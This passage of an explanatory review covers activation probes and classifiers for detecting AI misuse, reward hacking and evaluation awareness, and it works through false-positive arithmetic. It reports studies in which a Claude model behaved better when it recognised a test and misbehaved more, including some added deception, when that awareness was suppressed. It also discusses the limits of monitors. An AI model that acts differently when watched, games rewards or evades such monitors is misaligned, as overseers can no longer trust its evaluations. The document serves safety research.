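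The probe also had an advantage over Kimi K3 because the same labelling process produced its training and test data. The probe could learn how that process applied the policy, including any mistakes, while Kimi K3 had only a written prompt. Leaving uncertain chunks out of the test probably made every method look better. But some of the probe's apparent false positives may be correct. It flagged 21% of the supposedly harmless chunks in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones, and many of the flagged chunks looked harmful when the researchers read them.

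A flag also has to come early enough to be useful in real time. In 1,865 of the 2,828 harmful test conversations, the first flag came before or during the first harmful chunk. It came after that chunk in 795, and the probe flagged nothing in the other 168. Running the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, or by 0.6% when the probe had a graphics processor to itself. Other developers can now run probes this way with open-source software, such as the library that *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes.

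Alfano and colleagues note that the probe works for only one model and one policy, and that its labels come from a language model. They also did not test it on a model that tries to evade monitoring. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

### Labels that someone can check

Detecting misuse is easier than detecting lies mainly because someone can check the labels. If a user asks for help breaking into a company's network, a security expert can tell from the text whether the request breaks the policy. Experts did this for the short attacks in the Gemini study. To label a lie, they would also need to know what the model believes, which in the tests of hidden goals had to be inferred from the model's reasoning.

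Examples of misuse are also plentiful. Companies can write them, buy them or collect them from real use, and they can add harmless security questions so that a probe doesn't learn to flag every mention of hacking. Kirchhoff and Bunsen similarly used salts of known composition, but harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart than lithium and sodium. A request to scan a network may come from its owner or from a thief, and it may be impossible to tell which from the text.

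In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative to probes in which Anthropic's Claude answers a short question about the safety of each conversation after it replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier gave high priority. Companies often check one model's labels against another's in this way, but the resulting figures measure only agreement with the stronger classifier and don't account for harm that both methods miss.

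Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, is probably harder to label than misuse but easier than lying. The cheating is often visible in what the model does, but whether the model recognises it as cheating depends on its internal state. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, though this is the company's own account of its probes.

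### Does the model know it is being tested?

Anthropic tests its models in invented situations that tempt them to misbehave. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use. Anthropic therefore looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, including cases where the model did not mention being tested in its reasoning or reply.

Anthropic built a probe from pairs of artificial prompts that described the same situation. One prompt in each pair presented it as a test, for instance with the words "this is a test", and the other did not. The probe's direction was the difference of means. Because only one prompt in each pair mentioned testing, the probe may detect explicit talk of testing more than unspoken suspicion of it.

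Anthropic found the probe "somewhat noisy" and does not report how often it fired overall. The 8% to 17% rate of awareness of being tested that Astral Codex Ten attributes to the probe comes from a different method, which used an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic graded the verbaliser's descriptions together with the model's own text. It found awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%, for a total of 17%. In most of the 7.6%, the model did not mention the test. Anthropic had already removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation.

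The probe's scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results. Anthropic put more trust in cases where both gave a strong signal, and it counted the highest 5% of probe scores as strong. Because that cut-off is relative, some turns would pass it even if the model never suspected a test. In one case that both methods flagged, the model played a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet market and refused to buy enriched uranium. The model treated the danger as real in its reasoning, while the verbaliser's output described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

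Nobody has independent ground truth for such cases. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbaliser to describe activations by having a second model reconstruct them from the description. This rewards descriptions that help the reconstruction but does not directly reward accurate ones. The scenarios also really were artificial, so the activations could contain signs of this even if the model had drawn no conclusion from them.

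Anthropic's best control was a set of 465 transcripts of its staff's ordinary use of Claude Code, its programming tool. The verbaliser found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, so the method does not describe everything as a test. But ordinary programming is very different from an attempt to buy uranium, and Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in real high-stakes situations.

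### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic also tested whether evaluation awareness affected behaviour in an earlier version of the model. It derived three new directions from prompts about recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed, and subtracted each from the model's activations during the tests. As a control, it did the same with directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

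Suppressing the awareness directions made the model mention testing less often and moderately increased its misbehaviour. The largest increase was in helping people with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The effects varied between the directions, and some were no clearer than those of the controls. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it.

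Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows how much of the model's awareness of being tested the intervention removed. If it removed nearly all of it, the moderate increase is a fair estimate of how much better the model looked in the tests than it really was, but if it removed only a small part, the true difference could be much larger. The drop in mentions of testing doesn't show how much was removed, because the experiment was run to address awareness that the model doesn't mention.

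Suppressing the model's suspicion of a test may also have reduced its suspicion of users' motives, if the two partly share a direction. The model would then be more willing to help with misuse for a reason unrelated to whether it suspected a test. The random controls do not rule this out, since a sentence about a train has little to do with either kind of suspicion. Anthropic's experiment with the "unsafe and risky code" feature had already shown that an intervention's effect is hard to predict from a label. Anthropic limited the strength of the suppression to avoid strange outputs, but that does not show that the model's other abilities were intact.

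### Training from one to ten examples

Real examples of a model scheming against its developers may be very rare, but examples of normal behaviour are almost unlimited. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the normal examples can make up for the shortage. They trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers, using one to ten positive examples and either equally few negative examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

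| Average gain from the extra negative examples | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1–10 positive examples | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Honesty, 1–10 positive examples | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Spam, 50–150 positive examples | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Honesty, 50–150 positive examples | 0.007 | 0.041 |

These are averages for the five best kinds of probe. A simple calculation shows why the extra examples help and why the help is limited. If a probe uses the difference of means, and both classes vary equally, the variance of its estimate is proportional to

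1/n₊ + 1/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Five of each gives 0.4, and five positives with 1,750 negatives gives about 0.2. Even unlimited negatives could not reduce it further, so the remaining error comes from having only five positives. Ten positives would halve it again.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam emails based on the real ones. Adding enough to double the number of positives raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's style. Some of the artificial emails were also very similar to each other.

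The word "reliable" in the title is stronger than these results justify. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a language model and that they probed only one layer of each model. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives slightly improved AUROC but reduced recall by 0.031. Their main test sets also contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whereas the misbehaviour they hope to detect would be very rare.

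### A hundred cases in a million

Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful and a detector has a recall of 94%. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it flags 94 of the harmful conversations and

999,900 × 0.02 = 19,998

harmless ones. The next table keeps recall the same and lowers the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
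|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94 | 19,998 | 1 in 214 |
| 0.1% | 94 | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 94 | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

When Alfano and colleagues raised the threshold by moving from their 5% setting to their 1% setting, the share of harmful conversations they caught (recall) fell from 94% to 80%.

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions less than half the weight of missed attacks, because those questions are a small part of the traffic and an occasional mistake there is easier to accept.

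A second detector can remove many of the false alarms, but the number depends on how closely they resemble attacks. Suppose Flash checks all 20,092 conversations flagged at the 2% rate and catches 91.4% of the harmful ones, as it did with short attacks in the Gemini study. About 86 harmful conversations stay flagged. If the harmless ones are like ordinary short prompts, of which Flash flagged 0.3%, about 60 of them also stay flagged, and most of the final flags are correct. If they are like the harmless security questions, of which Flash flagged 14.1%, about 2,800 stay flagged, and only one flag in 34 is correct. The second case is probably closer to reality, because the harmless conversations that a probe flags tend to resemble attacks.

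Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. In the test on ordinary coding, one of the language models flagged none of 3,217 sessions, but Alfano and colleagues calculate that its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.12%. At that rate, a million harmless sessions would produce 1,200 false alarms.
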